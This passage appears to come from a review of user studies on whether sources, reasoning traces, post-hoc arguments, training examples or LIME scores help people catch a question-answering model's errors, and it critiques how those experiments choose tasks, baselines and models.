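Of the 308 people given links, 189 never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. But the linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant, and they let people check Theta's answer against text it hadn't written.

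Contradictions in the explanations also helped people catch errors. One explanation stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. The researchers hadn't planned which explanations would contain contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

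Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used problems that people were unlikely to be able to check. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems each from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from the language model DeepSeek R1, and half were wrong. Some groups also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer, or a summary of the trace. Others saw arguments that a second model had written afterwards, either only for the answer or both for and against it.

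| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this only for one-sided arguments. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points but barely changed acceptance of wrong ones, so they widened the gap between the two as much as two-sided arguments did. False trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%.

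These differences are also uncertain. Each group of 25 people judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points. Two-sided arguments lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points, which could easily be chance. The main results are reported without significance tests. Two-sided arguments are still promising, because they were the only addition that clearly gave people reasons to reject an answer.

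People's ratings were a poor guide to how faithful the explanations were. They rated the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, although a different model had written those arguments after seeing the answer. They rated the reasoning traces, which R1 had produced on the way to its answer, helpful in 56.5% of cases. On this task, where half the answers were wrong, people who found a trace helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. Those who found it unhelpful accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. As in the highlighting study, people did worse when they liked the explanation.

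### Training examples as a record of past mistakes

Researchers have hardly tested whether training examples help people catch a question-answering model's errors. The Quizbowl studies showed players such examples, but measured their accuracy and timing rather than whether they accepted the model's right and wrong guesses.

*On Evaluating Explanation Utility* reports the closest other test, in which people checked claims about non-disclosure agreements. A model predicted whether the contract supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. Participants could look at the prediction before making a first decision, then saw an explanation and made a final one. To make people think for themselves, the researchers took steps such as keeping them on each case for at least 90 seconds. Neither highlights nor influential training examples improved the decisions of people who already had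 the model's prediction and confidence.

Examples did better in a study of two other tasks. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people either guessed from a census profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each person first decided 16 cases alone. They then saw the same cases in a different order, with a model's prediction and an explanation, and said aloud what they were thinking. For half the cases, the explanation was LIME scores, shown as bars for the profiles and as coloured words for the biographies. For the other half, it was the two most similar training examples, each with its true label and the model's prediction.

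| Who decided | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Person with the model and LIME scores | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Person with the model and two examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People shown the examples were more accurate than either people alone or the model alone. Copying the true label of the nearest example would have been only 63% accurate on income and 60% on professions, so people must have used the examples in some other way.

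The detailed counts suggest that examples helped people catch wrong answers by showing them the model's past mistakes on similar cases. Across both tasks, people saw examples in 78 decisions where the model's prediction was wrong. In 23 of these, the model had also been wrong about both examples, and people made the right decision 20 times (87%). In the other 55, they were right only 14 times (25%). The model had never been wrong about both examples when its prediction was right, so two past mistakes were a very reliable warning.

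LIME scores gave no such clear warning. The positive and negative scores sometimes nearly cancelled out, which could mean the model was unsure, but this was a weak signal and few people commented on it. The highlights also seemed to discourage people from reading the whole text. One participant complained that the colours made them "think less". When people answered correctly and then saw a wrong prediction, they kept their answer in 13 of 31 cases with LIME scores and in 24 of 38 with examples.

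The examples helped in this way because of their true labels and the model's record on similar cases, so they didn't need to be faithful explanations. Chen and colleagues chose them by comparing the input data directly, without measuring influence or using the model's internal representations.

A question-answering interface could do something similar by showing two related questions, each with the correct answer and the model's answer. Training questions might not work well for this, because a large model may have learned most of them so well that it rarely gets them wrong. The developer would probably need questions the model hadn't trained on, and the display would then no longer be training-example attribution.

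Chen and colleagues call their numerical results exploratory. Their participants were few and unusually well qualified (73% had graduate degrees), and thinking aloud may have made them more careful. No group saw the model's prediction without an explanation, so the study can compare examples with LIME scores but can't show how much either helps beyond the prediction alone. An earlier study by Wang and Yin found the opposite, that examples were less useful than feature scores.

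### Who wants to see training examples

Many users may not want training examples as explanations. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues interviewed ten people who used or developed machine-learning systems at work, in fields such as health care and human resources. None had heard of training-example attribution. The users were generally not interested in training data, and one who was curious about how the system worked had no time to look into it. But the developers often traced a model's errors to its data and thought the method could help them.

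The researchers then surveyed 31 people with experience developing models. They had to investigate one error by a bird classifier and one by a credit-scoring model, using a tool that could show one to ten training examples. Nobody chose to see just one, and in 64% of cases they chose ten. They explained that a group of examples gives a better overview of what went wrong and lets them check their own theory of the cause.

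Wanting more information may be only part of why participants chose ten. The tool also showed how each change to the data would affect the model, and some participants tried every setting and submitted the one that improved the model most. But a preference for groups fits what is known about influence, since removing a single example usually changes an answer very little.

The developers didn't agree on what the scores should measure either. Of their choices, 38% were for the effect of removing an example, 39% for the effect of giving it more weight, and 23% for the effect of changing its label. The right choice depended on what the developer suspected. Someone who thinks the data contains too few pictures of a bird wants to know what adding more would do, and a removal score doesn't directly measure that. A person deciding whether to accept an answer can't remove, reweight or relabel examples.

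### Problems with the studies themselves

*On Evaluating Explanation Utility* also criticizes how researchers choose tasks for such experiments and sets out conditions for a good task. People should have a real reason to want the model's output, and the inputs should be ones the model would receive in practice. The task should take some effort, or people should be bad at it, since otherwise they don't need help. The model should be good enough to be worth consulting, but not so good that a person has nothing to add. Ideally, a wrong decision could also do some harm.

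The researchers checked 53 datasets from earlier work on explanations against these conditions. Only 17 were suitable for studying reliance, and only four of those also involved more serious risks and had no quality problems. CommonsenseQA, one of the most popular datasets, asks questions that people can answer without a model's help, such as what a waiter will do at the end of a meal.

The condition about effort weakens the highlighting study by Pafla and colleagues, which used passages of 125 to 175 words. In the critique, texts of up to 272 words, which take about a minute to read, count as too short to need much effort. Highlights might save more time in a long contract, where a reader can't easily check everything, and Pafla and colleagues make a similar point. But their participants accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, so even short passages were harder to check than their length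 suggests.

The age of the model matters too. On the contract task, a newer model scored 24.5 points higher than BERT on a combined measure of accuracy for supported and contradicted claims. Having people work with a computer on that task made sense only with the newer model. Pafla and colleagues used BERT, which was already six years old, and chose mistakes in which its answer shared no words with the correct one. People might find a current model's mistakes harder to spot.

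The study of training examples and LIME scores has a different weakness, which is that few people need a program for its tasks of guessing a stranger's income and identifying someone's profession from a biography. The gain of about ten points may therefore not hold for real decisions. This affects the comparison between examples and LIME scores less, because people used both on the same tasks.

The critique also recommends comparing explanations with a simple alternative, the model's prediction and its confidence score. The studies by Pafla, Kim, Palod and Chen and their colleagues didn't include this comparison, so where an explanation or a source helped, a confidence score might have helped as much and taken less time to read. The contract study showed people the model's confidence, and the explanations added nothing to it.

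Most of these experiments used models that were wrong far more often than a current chatbot would be on ordinary questions, because researchers need enough wrong answers to study. This limits what the overall accuracy figures can show. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and an explanation raises the acceptance of all its answers by 10 points. By the earlier formula, the share of correct decisions would rise by 9 points, so the explanation would look successful even though people would also accept more wrong answers. The separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are more informative, though they might also change once people learned that the model was usually right.

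The critique suggests a different arrangement for such models, in which a second program flags the answers that are likely to be wrong and a person reviews only those. This gives the reviewer a good reason to doubt the answer, which a highlight alone doesn't provide. In the contract experiments, the explanations for these doubtful predictions often pointed to the correct evidence even though the prediction was wrong, so a highlight could help the reviewer find the relevant clause and work out the right answer.
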